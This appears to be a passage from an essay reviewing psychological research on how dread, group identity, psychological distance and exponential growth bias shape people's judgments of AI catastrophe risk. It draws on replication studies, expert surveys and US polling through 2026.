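The best-known of these results has a poor replication record. In *Many Labs 2*, a large replication project, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the choice between the kiss and the money with thousands of people and did not find the reversal. The results for shocks may also have another explanation. In *Valuing Money and Things*, McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) found that people are less sensitive to probability whenever an outcome isn't an amount of money. It's much harder to say what 1% of a shock is worth than to take 1% of $20, whether or not the shock is frightening.

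People who can't judge how much a small chance matters might ignore it. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), McClelland, Schulze and Coursey had people bid for insurance against small chances of losing money. Some bid nothing, while others bid far more than the average loss. A 1% chance of catastrophe could divide people similarly, with some treating it as zero and others as a near certainty.

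In all of these experiments, the researchers told participants the probability, so the answers show how much participants cared about a known chance. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have to estimate the probability themselves, and evidence of probability neglect can't show whether fear would raise their estimates.

### Dread can make people look away

A frightening risk can also lead people to avoid information. Huntington's disease is an inherited, fatal brain disease, and the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of developing it. A genetic test can tell them whether they will. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) found that few people at risk took the test before they had symptoms. Those who hadn't taken it were optimistic about their health and made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they didn't have the disease.

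Declining the test can be reasonable, because there is no cure and bad news might spoil healthy years. But the reasons for declining it are not evidence that the risk is below 50%. Someone who thinks nothing can be done about AI could make the same mistake by putting the subject aside for peace of mind and then coming to believe it isn't serious. The Huntington's study makes this plausible, but it doesn't show how many people dismiss AI risk for that reason.

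Large numbers of deaths can also leave people unmoved. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. The same grant had to save about eleven times as many people to seem worthwhile, apparently because each life seemed a smaller part of the problem.

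Other evidence for this numbness is weaker. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) reported that people gave an average of $2.38 to a charity after reading about one hungry girl, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with about a thousand people and found no such difference. That result is not a strong reason to doubt the grant study, which didn't involve an individual victim, but the grant study tested for numbness in only one way.

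If numbness to large numbers is real, it should affect how much people care about AI catastrophe more than how likely they think it is. Eight hundred million deaths may feel little worse than eight million. This would make people give too little weight to the worst outcomes, whereas neglecting probability could make them give too much. Someone's strong feelings about AI are therefore not enough to tell whether their judgment is wrong, or in which direction.

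### How experts and the public rate AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) applied the rating method to AI in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 statements drawn at random from a list of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". They said how likely each development was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

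The table gives the averages on a scale from −100% to 100%, where zero is the midpoint. The percentages are not probabilities.

| Average rating | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen within ten years | 25.2% | 12.7% |
| Risky | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Useful | 15.3% | −5.2% |
| Good overall | −4.0% | −19.7% |

The experts expected more of these developments to happen than the public did, and were less worried about them. But the public thought it more likely that AI will destroy humanity and that humans will lose control of it. Dread could explain this, since extinction and loss of control are among the most dreadful risks. However, the public also thought it more likely that AI would make people lonely, which is hardly a dread risk. The public may be generally more pessimistic about AI, or the experts may be too optimistic about the field they chose.

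The survey results are also consistent with the affect heuristic. Members of the public who rated AI as riskier tended to rate it as less useful (a correlation of −0.64). The correlation was weaker among experts (−0.30), possibly because they know enough to judge risk and usefulness separately. But some people will have received more unpleasant statements than others by chance, and those people would report high risk and low usefulness even without relying on a general feeling about AI.

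Brauner and colleagues didn't ask about dread or novelty, so their results can't place AI on the 1978 map beside nuclear power. AI's position would probably depend on which kind people had in mind, because they choose to use a chatbot and can stop, but nobody chooses to live through a takeover by AI systems.

People also seem to worry more about a danger when it is named. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 students, most of them studying computer or data science in the United States. The students were much more concerned about named risks, such as "autonomous weapons", than about realistic applications that carried the same risks but were described without naming them, such as drones that respond automatically to threats. The students may have overlooked the dangers in the applications, or reacted to alarming words. They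 may also have reasoned that an application can go well, while a named harm is bad by definition.

### When experts' concerns and severity ratings came apart

Experts may also worry most about risks that they don't consider the most severe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries about 24 risks. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

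For each risk in their own area, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity. Assuming organisations and governments took no new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest probability at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%.

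The researchers also asked every expert to pick the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power, picked by 23.5%. Both also ranked near the top for severity. But overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among the concerns and only twentieth for severity. Competition between AI developers tied for the highest severity score but wasn't among the five most common concerns.

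Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience might be responsible, meaning that some risks come to mind more easily, especially when they lie outside an expert's own field. They also suggest that the experts may have cared about things the severity scale didn't capture. An experiment by Emir Efendić with 143 people, summarised by Newswise, gives some support to the first idea. People's judgments of a risk were more strongly related to how easily they could recall cases of it than to their feelings, although recalling cases also changed their feelings.

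Dread is a poor explanation for the mismatch between overreliance's severity rating and its ranking as a top concern. People rely on AI voluntarily and can usually stop, and the harm tends to be gradual, so this risk should score low on dread. Experts may worry about it because they see it every day. The mismatch could also arise because only 34 to 163 specialists rated the severity of each risk, while the whole panel chose the top concerns. The rankings also exaggerate some differences, since the five risks rated most severe all had mean scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

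### Whether dread is a bias

There is a good argument that dread is a reasonable response to certain risks. Dread is associated with large death tolls, a lack of consent, and benefits that go to people other than those in danger, all of which are legitimate reasons to object to a technology. Someone can consistently accept the risks of mountain climbing and object to a company imposing an equal risk on them.

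The potential for disaster can matter even when the expected number of deaths is the same. Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year, and another has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. Both kill 100 people a year on average. But a society can plan for 100 deaths a year, while 100,000 deaths at once might overwhelm its hospitals and government. The difference is even greater for extinction, because nobody would be left to recover.

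The argument works for decisions about which risks to accept, but it doesn't justify raising a probability. Most numerical measures of risk, according to the National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, combine how probable a hazard is with how undesirable it is:

risk = probability × badness

A person might give an AI catastrophe a 1% chance and a severe recession a 20% chance, and think the catastrophe would be a thousand times worse. If the recession's severity is set at 1, the expected harm is 10 for the catastrophe (0.01 × 1,000) and 0.2 for the recession (0.2 × 1). This person should be much more worried about AI, and can say so without changing the 1%. Raising it to 5% because the outcome is horrifying would count the horror twice, since the severity figure already includes it.

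People do seem to judge an event more likely because its consequences are worse, in at least some circumstances. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events*, showed participants a clear visual display of how likely an event was. When people could do something about the event, they judged it more likely if its consequences were extremely bad than if they were mild, even though the display showed the same probability. The researchers suggest that people gave higher estimates because overestimating a serious risk feels safer than underestimating it.

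Caution makes sense when choosing how much to spend on protection, but building it into a risk estimate makes the estimate unreliable for anyone else who uses it. A safety researcher might raise an estimate because complacency could be deadly, and an official might lower one because a false alarm could cause panic or waste money. Both would be mixing what they expect with what they fear would happen if people believed the wrong number.

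The classic studies of dread can't isolate its effect on probability estimates, because their participants gave a single score for "risk". A better test for AI would define the catastrophe precisely and randomly assign forecasters to read either a plain or a frightening description of it. If the frightening version produced higher probabilities, dread would be a likely cause. Both versions would have to describe the same chain of events, because a forecaster who learns of a new way for things to go wrong has a good reason to raise their estimate.

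## How group identity affects the judgment of risk

People can also prefer one belief about a danger because of who shares it. Someone with no strong feelings about climate change may still find it awkward to be the only person at work who worries about it, or the only one who doesn't. In identity-protective cognition, a kind of motivated reasoning, people weigh evidence with the directional goal of keeping their beliefs in line with those of a group they belong to.

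Most of the research concerns American politics, where the two parties disagree about several risks that scientists have studied closely. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI would end humanity, but by September 2026 liberals were much more worried. Knowing how much identity has affected judgments in older disputes can help show whether it explains this change.

### Why a group might care about a risk

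The anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that people tend to blame harms such as sickness on behaviour that breaks their society's rules. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky used this idea to explain American disputes over pollution and nuclear power. Their "cultural theory" classifies ways of life by "group" (how much control the collective has over individuals) and "grid" (how much people's roles and authority depend on rank). According to the theory, people who favour equality and collective control are drawn to warnings of environmental disaster because the warnings justify restricting businesses they blame for inequality. People who favour rank and individual freedom resist the same warnings because they want to protect business and established authority from interference.

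Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, worked with psychologists to make the theory testable with surveys. They called people who favour rank and individual freedom "hierarchical individualists", and people who favour equality and collective responsibility "egalitarian communitarians". Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes, and Risk Perception*, argued that such worldviews explain only a small part of the variation in how people see risks.

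Very few factual questions divide people this way. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, point out that Americans don't split along political lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections. They expect group identity to affect people's answers only once opposing answers have become symbols of loyalty to competing groups.

### When agreeing with the group pays

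Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, argue that it can be in a person's own interest to conform to their group's views. They imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who becomes anxious about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who decides that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Either could lose friends over it, but neither noticeably affects the climate as a voter or consumer, so a mistaken belief about climate change does them almost no harm in itself.

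Suppose the refinery worker expects climate change to cost them $100,000 and has a one in 100 million chance of tipping national policy. Forming the right belief is worth a tenth of a cent to them ($100,000 ÷ 100,000,000), which is less than one friendly lunch is worth. But if everyone reasons like this, the country may take much longer to agree on the facts and deal with the danger. Kahan and colleagues call this a tragedy of the commons, like the overgrazing of shared land.

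The argument holds only if people consider just the consequences for themselves. For someone who cares about strangers, a one in 100 million chance of saving eight billion people is worth as much as saving 80 lives, which is a strong reason to get AI risk right. The argument also doesn't apply to people with substantial influence, such as a president or the head of an AI company. And it better explains why the refinery worker might keep quiet about climate change than why they would stop believing in it. Kahan and colleagues reply, in effect, that people unconsciously look for and believe information that supports their group's values, partly to avoid the discomfort of disagreeing with the group.

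### Science literacy and climate change

Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,540 American adults to test whether people disagree about climate change only because they don't understand the science. If so, people who know more science should agree more with each other. The researchers measured knowledge of basic physics and biology, and numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. Participants then rated the risk climate change posed to health, safety or prosperity, from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk).

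Egalitarian communitarians gave an average rating of 7.4, and hierarchical individualists gave 3.15. The difference was bigger than participants' party and ideology alone would predict. Overall, concern fell very slightly as science literacy (a correlation of −0.05) and numeracy (−0.09) rose.

Among egalitarian communitarians, people who scored higher on a combined measure of science literacy and numeracy were slightly more worried (0.08), while among hierarchical individualists they were slightly less worried (−0.12). The two groups therefore differed most among the people best equipped to understand the evidence. The researchers found the same pattern for nuclear power.

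The correlations behind this result are tiny, although it is often quoted as if education drove people apart. The combined score accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in concern among egalitarian communitarians and 1.4% among hierarchical individualists (the squares of the correlations). The gap of more than four points between the groups is far more striking.

Neither finding shows that people were protecting their identities. The best-informed members of each group have probably also read the most by commentators their group trusts, which could widen the disagreement between groups even if everyone were trying to be accurate. Kahan and colleagues called their interpretation provisional and said experiments should test it.

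### The skin cream experiment

The 2017 paper reports such an experiment. Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a numeracy test and then a made-up study to interpret. In one version, researchers had tried out a new cream for skin rashes, with these results:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

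Patients did better without the cream. Of the 298 who used it, 75% got better (223 ÷ 298), compared with 84% of the 128 who didn't (107 ÷ 128). Most people who glance at these numbers think the cream works. They see that many more users got better than got worse, and that more users than non-users got better, but they don't account for the larger number of users.

The experimenters swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the right answer. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as a study of gun control. The rows were cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns were cities where crime fell or rose. The experimenters swapped these headings too, so that the data showed the ban reducing crime in one version and increasing it in the other.

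Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. In the skin cream versions, 75% of people in the top tenth for numeracy answered correctly, and political views made no meaningful difference. In the gun control versions, only 57% of the top tenth were right. Liberal Democrats did better when the data showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when the data showed an increase.

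Surprisingly, Kahan and colleagues found a larger political gap in accuracy among more numerate people. Among people with low numeracy, those whose politics favoured the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to be right than those whose politics favoured the wrong one. Among people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points. The researchers concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, accepting the answer from a quick glance when it was welcome and doing the division when it was not.

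A forecaster who stops checking at the first reassuring result makes the same mistake. If Kahan and colleagues were right, technical skill would make it worse, because a skilled person is more likely to find the flaw in an unwelcome calculation. But their estimate of how much numeracy widened the gap was imprecise, at 20 points plus or minus 16.

### What the replications found

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect of numeracy. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) tested 746 people in Western Europe with data about immigration. It reported a motivated numeracy effect, but highly numerate people weren't more polarised. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), a large study, did not clearly reproduce the original pattern.

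Defenders of the original experiment thought some of the failures to replicate it were due more to flaws in the replications than to flaws in the original. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, questioned whether one early failed attempt was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters argued that small samples of easily recruited volunteers might not include enough typical Americans.

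Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to answer this objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They tested 2,355 people from a panel representative of the American population, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They used the original numbers but assigned each participant to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

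Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate participants also did better, but numeracy helped almost equally whether the correct answer was welcome or unwelcome (regression coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110). For gun control, the original topic, the political bias was 19 points in the less numerate half of the sample and 2 points in the more numerate half, and the 2-point bias could easily be chance. Taxes were the only topic on which numeracy seemed to increase the bias, and that result wasn't statistically significant.

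Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent team that had reproduced the numeracy effect, in Australia, six studies that had failed to, and three that had mixed results. Their own study is the strongest evidence on the question, and it makes it hard to defend the claim that clever people are generally more biased. Ability may still make bias worse on particular topics, as *Sorting Fact from Fiction* found.

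The basic political bias did survive, however, and it remained at about 8 points when Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for participants' prior beliefs about the policy. Those beliefs therefore don't seem to explain all of the bias. But a single survey question can't capture everything a person believes, so some of the 8 points may reflect beliefs the question missed.

The better replication therefore gives a smaller and simpler result than the famous study. People make somewhat more mistakes when the right answer is bad news for their side. Being good with numbers helps them get the answer right but doesn't protect them from this effect. An AI researcher's mathematical training is neither evidence that their estimate is impartial nor a reason for extra suspicion.

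### Giving people a reason to doubt climate change

Researchers can't easily change someone's political party to see what happens to their beliefs. In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) tested a different motive, the wish to excuse one's own selfishness. They recruited 4,000 American adults, and the journal accepted their plan before they collected the data.

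Some participants could take $20 for themselves from a donation meant to fight climate change. Others could only decide how to split $20 between two climate charities. Both groups then guessed how many climate scientists out of 100 doubted that humans were the main cause of global warming, and could earn money for an accurate guess. If people deny climate change to feel better about harming the climate, the first group should have guessed higher.

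About 41% of them took the money, so many participants had something to excuse. Motivated reasoning predicts that the tempted group would guess a higher number of doubting scientists, but it guessed an average of 33, while the other group guessed nearly 36. That difference is small and could be chance. The experiment was large enough for its results to make an increase of even one scientist in 100 unlikely.

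Stoetzer and Zimmermann let other participants choose between an accurate video about climate change and one that played it down. About half chose the misleading video, whether or not they had been able to keep the $20. People who knew in advance that they could watch the misleading video were not significantly more likely to take the money (44%, compared with 41%).

Stoetzer and Zimmermann say they tested self-interest, not party loyalty, so it would be a mistake to cite their study as evidence against identity-protective cognition. Twenty dollars is also a much weaker motive than a career or a circle of friends, and the payment for accuracy gave people a reason to resist it. IZA, the institute in Bonn where both researchers worked, suggested in its summary of the study that some groups may have made denying climate change part of their political identity. That may be true, but the experiment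 didn't vary identity, so it can't show whether identity caused the denial.

The experiment weakens the assumption that people will believe whatever excuses their behaviour. Someone who says that engineers must be playing down the danger of AI because they profit from it relies on a similar assumption, and should have evidence for it.

### Party and COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic shows how quickly a new danger can become political. In July 2020, the Pew Research Center found that 85% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning people considered the coronavirus a major threat to the health of the American population, compared with 46% of Republicans and Republican-leaning people. *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Gollwitzer et al., 2020) found that behaviour differed too, using location data from about 15 million smartphones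 a day. Between March and May 2020, counties that had voted for Donald Trump in 2016 did 14% less physical distancing than counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton.

Party was more strongly related to distancing than population density or the number of local cases was, and the gap in distancing between Republicans and Democrats grew over time. Some of the gap could have been a sensible response to local conditions, because Republicans were more likely to live in sparsely populated places that the virus reached late.

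Some evidence suggests that political leaders helped cause such differences. *More Than Words* (Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, 2023) examines Brazil, where President Jair Bolsonaro publicly dismissed the danger of COVID-19 and advised against isolation. Afterwards, social distancing weakened in places that supported him relative to places that didn't. Long-standing differences between these places would not easily explain the timing.

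However, *Political partisanship influences behavioral responses to governors' recommendations for COVID-19 prevention in the United States* (Grossman et al., 2020) found that Democratic-leaning counties responded more strongly when a Republican governor recommended staying at home than when a Democratic one did. Perhaps residents took the warning more seriously because it came from someone with a political reason not to give it. These studies show that leaders' words can change behaviour, but not how much of the American party gap those words explain.

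Partisans also seem able to disagree without misreading data. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 Democrats and Republicans problems about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine, and found no significant political difference in how often they were right. If people can agree on what a table of numbers shows and still disagree about the pandemic, their disagreement may come from which information reaches them, whom they trust or what they are willing to give up for safety.

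### How the parties came to differ about AI

In 2023, concern about AI was common and differed little between political groups. YouGov asked 20,810 American adults that year about the possibility that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned at the time. In another YouGov poll, reported in WIOD's *Poll* (2023), nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans thought AI could someday threaten humanity's existence.

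The agreement may have lasted until late 2025. Travis M. analysed an October 2025 survey for the website Clearer Thinking and found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. By the following autumn, several polls showed a gap, including one in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and one by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

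| Poll | Response | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% |
| WIOD, August 2023 | AI could someday threaten human existence | 75% | 78% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | AI risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| Fortune, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |

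The two rows on AI ending humanity compare liberals with conservatives, while the other rows compare Democrats with Republicans. The 17-point gap in September 2026 opened because liberals became more worried. Conservatives' answers barely changed in three years, despite rapid progress in AI and public warnings from people who build it.

The parties still agreed on some questions. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competing with countries such as China. A Republican could therefore consider AI as dangerous as a Democrat does and still not want it to slow down, so the parties' disagreement over AI's speed isn't necessarily about risk.

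Party differences in AI use also have little to do with politics. In *The Politics of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for education, and it reversed when they also compared people in similar occupations and industries. But they found that a gap of 4.2 percentage points had opened between the parties in the perceived risk of losing jobs to AI, where there had been no clear gap through 2025.

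*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) summarises a study of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians, which found that beliefs about AI's economic effects were already dividing along political lines. The researchers warned that politicians could easily exploit the division. The study did not ask about catastrophe, and people who expect AI to take jobs may not expect it to cause deaths.

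### Trump's statements as a cue

Republicans could have learned from President Trump's statements what their side thought about AI risk. According to Fortune, Trump opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage, even as leaders of companies building the most advanced models called for a slowdown. This reason doesn't imply that AI is safe, but a supporter might still hear it as reassurance.

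Trump's position might have kept Republicans calm while liberals grew more worried, or it might have made liberals more worried because they distrusted him and he wanted to press on. The numbers in the table are consistent with either explanation, and also with Trump having made no difference.

If Trump began to warn that AI was dangerous, and later polls found that Republicans who paid attention to politics had become more worried while other Republicans hadn't, his words would be a likely cause. Even then, following a leader isn't always identity-protective cognition. Presidents receive intelligence briefings that voters don't, so a voter who trusts the president may reasonably treat a warning or a reassurance as evidence.

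### Identity, trust or information

Different levels of trust in the government could produce the party gap without any motivated reasoning. Imagine two voters who agree that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the government does little, and a 2% chance if it imposes strict safeguards. One thinks there is an 80% chance of strict safeguards and the other thinks there is a 20% chance. Their estimates of the overall risk are:

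- for the first voter, 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%
- for the second voter, 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%

The second voter's estimate is more than twice as high, although the two voters agree about the technology. A liberal who was calm under President Biden in 2023 could have become more worried in 2026 for this reason alone. Pollsters could check by asking people how likely a catastrophe would be if Congress passed a specific set of safeguards. If liberals and conservatives gave similar answers, their disagreement would be mostly about the government.

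Trust in AI companies is a less promising explanation on the evidence so far. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Distrust that widespread must include many people in both parties, though one party might still be more distrustful.

Differences in information could also matter. Liberals and conservatives follow different news and may have heard different amounts about the warnings from Anthropic's staff in September 2026. According to Bloom and Makridis, Democrats also work in occupations that are more exposed to AI, so they may have seen more of what it can do. A third possibility is that the groups' membership changed. If some people who were already worried about AI started calling themselves liberals between 2023 and 2026, the gap would have grown without anyone changing their mind about AI.

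Some of the gap between Democrats and Republicans may come from a more general attitude to technology, or to the companies that sell it. When YouGov asked about the chance of "a technology" ending humanity, without specifying AI, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

It is still reasonable to suspect that group identity contributed to the change, because the change resembles what happened with COVID-19 and the experiments show a modest political bias. The effect is equally hard to attribute to either side. Liberals may have adopted a worry that fits their dislike of Trump and large companies, or conservatives may have resisted evidence that would otherwise have worried them.

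An experiment that varied people's sense of identity would be better evidence than any of these polls. Wang (2026) registered one in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*. It randomly assigns 600 to 800 people to reflect on their economic identity, their cultural identity or neither. Participants then divide $100 among organisations that deal with AI's economic and social effects, and give their views on policies such as job retraining. The design could show whether thinking about their group changes what people want done about AI. But it doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is, so an effect on donations wouldn't show that identity had changed their estimates.

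## How psychological distance affects the judgment of risk

A danger can also seem less serious because it seems far away. An event is psychologically distant when it feels far off in time or space, seems unlikely, or would happen to people unlike oneself. An AI takeover in 2060 would affect everybody, but it might still feel far off and hard to believe in. If distance makes people neglect such a danger, someone might dismiss AI risk without wanting any particular conclusion to be true, much as a 22-year-old ignores their pension. Campaigners have long explained inaction on climate change this way, but the evidence for this explanation has turned out weaker than it looked.

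### Whether distance makes thinking abstract

The best-known account is construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out in a 2010 review. According to the theory, people picture distant things abstractly and near things concretely. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla et al., 2026) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year beforehand, a guest thinks about well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. Someone who considers an AI catastrophe distant might likewise think of "the end of humanity" without picturing a failed power grid or a dead relative.

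Calderon and colleagues tested the theory with 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories. Each took part in an experiment on one of the four kinds of distance. Participants in the time experiment imagined doing everyday activities either tomorrow or next year. Those in the likelihood experiment imagined helping a friend move house if the friend got a new job, which had either a 95% or a 5% chance of happening. For each activity, participants chose between an abstract description and a concrete one. Locking a door, for example, could be described as "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock".

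Distance made almost no difference to how abstractly people thought. People who imagined next year chose the abstract description 9.41 times out of 19 on average, and people who imagined tomorrow chose it 9.09 times. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary between people), compared with 0.92 in the original study. The effects of space (0.04) and likelihood (0.03) could easily be chance. Social distance seemed to make people think less abstractly (−0.27), but only because the questionnaire's abstract descriptions also sounded nicer, and people chose nicer descriptions for someone similar to themselves. The effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for this.

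Defenders of construal level theory argue in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that the project included inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions. They report a new study and a reanalysis that both show an effect of time. Inattention doesn't seem to be the main problem, because the estimated effect of time stayed at 0.08 when Calderon and colleagues left out people who couldn't remember what they had been asked to imagine. Another project, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), repeated 20 randomly chosen studies with much larger samples and failed to reproduce 19 of them.

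Time may still have a small effect. An experimenter would need about 4,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08, and the typical earlier experiment had 70. An effect that small is unlikely to explain why one person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 20%.

### Whether people think climate change is far away

Distance could reduce concern without making people think abstractly. In *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012) found that British people who felt closer to climate change were generally more concerned about it. They also found that participants who expected severe effects in developing countries were more prepared to act. They recommended communication that reduces distance, but thought that describing serious distant effects could also help.

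Even in that survey, many people didn't think climate change was distant. According to the University of Nottingham's *Climate change message needs to be closer to home to hit home*, 52.6% of the 1,822 people interviewed in early 2010 expected it to affect their local area, and 41% thought Britain was already feeling the effects. Fewer than 15% thought the effects would never come or were more than a century away.

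People's level of concern could also affect how distant a risk seems to them. Someone who doubts that climate change is serious, perhaps for political reasons, will probably say that its effects are far off, while someone who is already worried may see any flood as a sign of it.

Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for treating distance as a major barrier to action. Most people in opinion polls thought climate change was happening now and nearby. The figures depend heavily on the question, as Reynolds (2024) shows in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* In one poll, 82% of Europeans said climate change affected their everyday lives, but in another, only 21% of British people said it had already affected them significantly.

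The review found that people who saw climate change as more distant were less likely to act in some studies, but equally or more likely to act in others. Across 30 studies, it also found little evidence that making climate change feel closer leads people to do more about it. For example, people who watched videos about its local effects didn't differ in their intentions from people who watched videos about distant ones.

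In UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), psychologist Ben Newell discusses the review and notes that the share of Australians who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24% to 42% between 2018 and 2022. He attributes this largely to the 2019–20 bushfires, but doubts that it helps to describe the change as a reduction in psychological distance. The fires were also evidence of how much damage a hotter climate can do, so people had good reason to become more concerned whether or not the danger felt closer.

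Distance may instead affect what people base their judgments on. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* describes two experiments in which participants who focused on distant effects relied more on their scepticism about climate change, while those who focused on nearby effects relied more on their fear. If so, making a risk seem closer might do little to change the judgments of people who aren't afraid of it, which could help explain the mixed results.

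### How exponential growth makes near events look far

People can also think an event is far off because they misjudge how fast something is growing. Suppose a virus has infected 100 people and the number doubles every three days. There will be 200 cases after 3 days and 3,200 after 15 (100 × 2⁵). Someone who sees the first 100 new cases and expects another 100 every three days will predict only 600 by day 15. They won't expect 3,200 cases until day 93, so they will place an event that is about two weeks away about three months away.

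Psychologists call this mistake exponential growth bias. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, studied it in the United States in March 2020, when COVID-19 cases were doubling about every three days. In their first experiment, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 46%. Since they overestimated the earlier totals, they weren't simply playing down the epidemic.

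In a second experiment, a short warning about the mistake made guesses more accurate and increased support for social distancing. In a third, the researchers told all participants the current number of cases and how fast it was doubling. Some participants then predicted the number 15 days later directly, while others worked up to it in three-day steps. Those who worked in steps gave final estimates 173% higher and were more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown.

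Politics may still affect who makes the mistake. In the first experiment, conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which Lammers and colleagues connect to President Trump playing down the virus. But politics can't easily explain the third experiment's result, because the researchers randomly chose who worked in steps and gave everyone the same figures.

Exponential growth also doesn't last forever. The United States had about 200,000 COVID-19 cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, they would have exceeded the country's population in early May. A forecaster who continues a curve for too long will make the opposite mistake and think a distant or impossible event is near.

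People who mistake exponential growth for linear growth can think dangers from AI are further away than they are. Suppose AI systems can do tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every six months. In under four years, they will be able to do tasks that take a person a month (about 160 working hours). Someone who expects the length to grow by one hour every six months will think this is about 80 years away, and may honestly regard any danger as a problem for their grandchildren. Whether the doubling will continue, and whether systems that can do longer tasks are more dangerous, are separate questions that need evidence about AI.

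### When people expect dangerous AI

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a US survey in which the median guess in 2023 was two years until artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as broadly capable as a person) and five years until superintelligence. These short estimates are evidence against the idea that people dismiss AI risk mainly because it feels far off in time. However, the medians leave out people who answered "never", so they make the public's expectations look somewhat sooner than they were.

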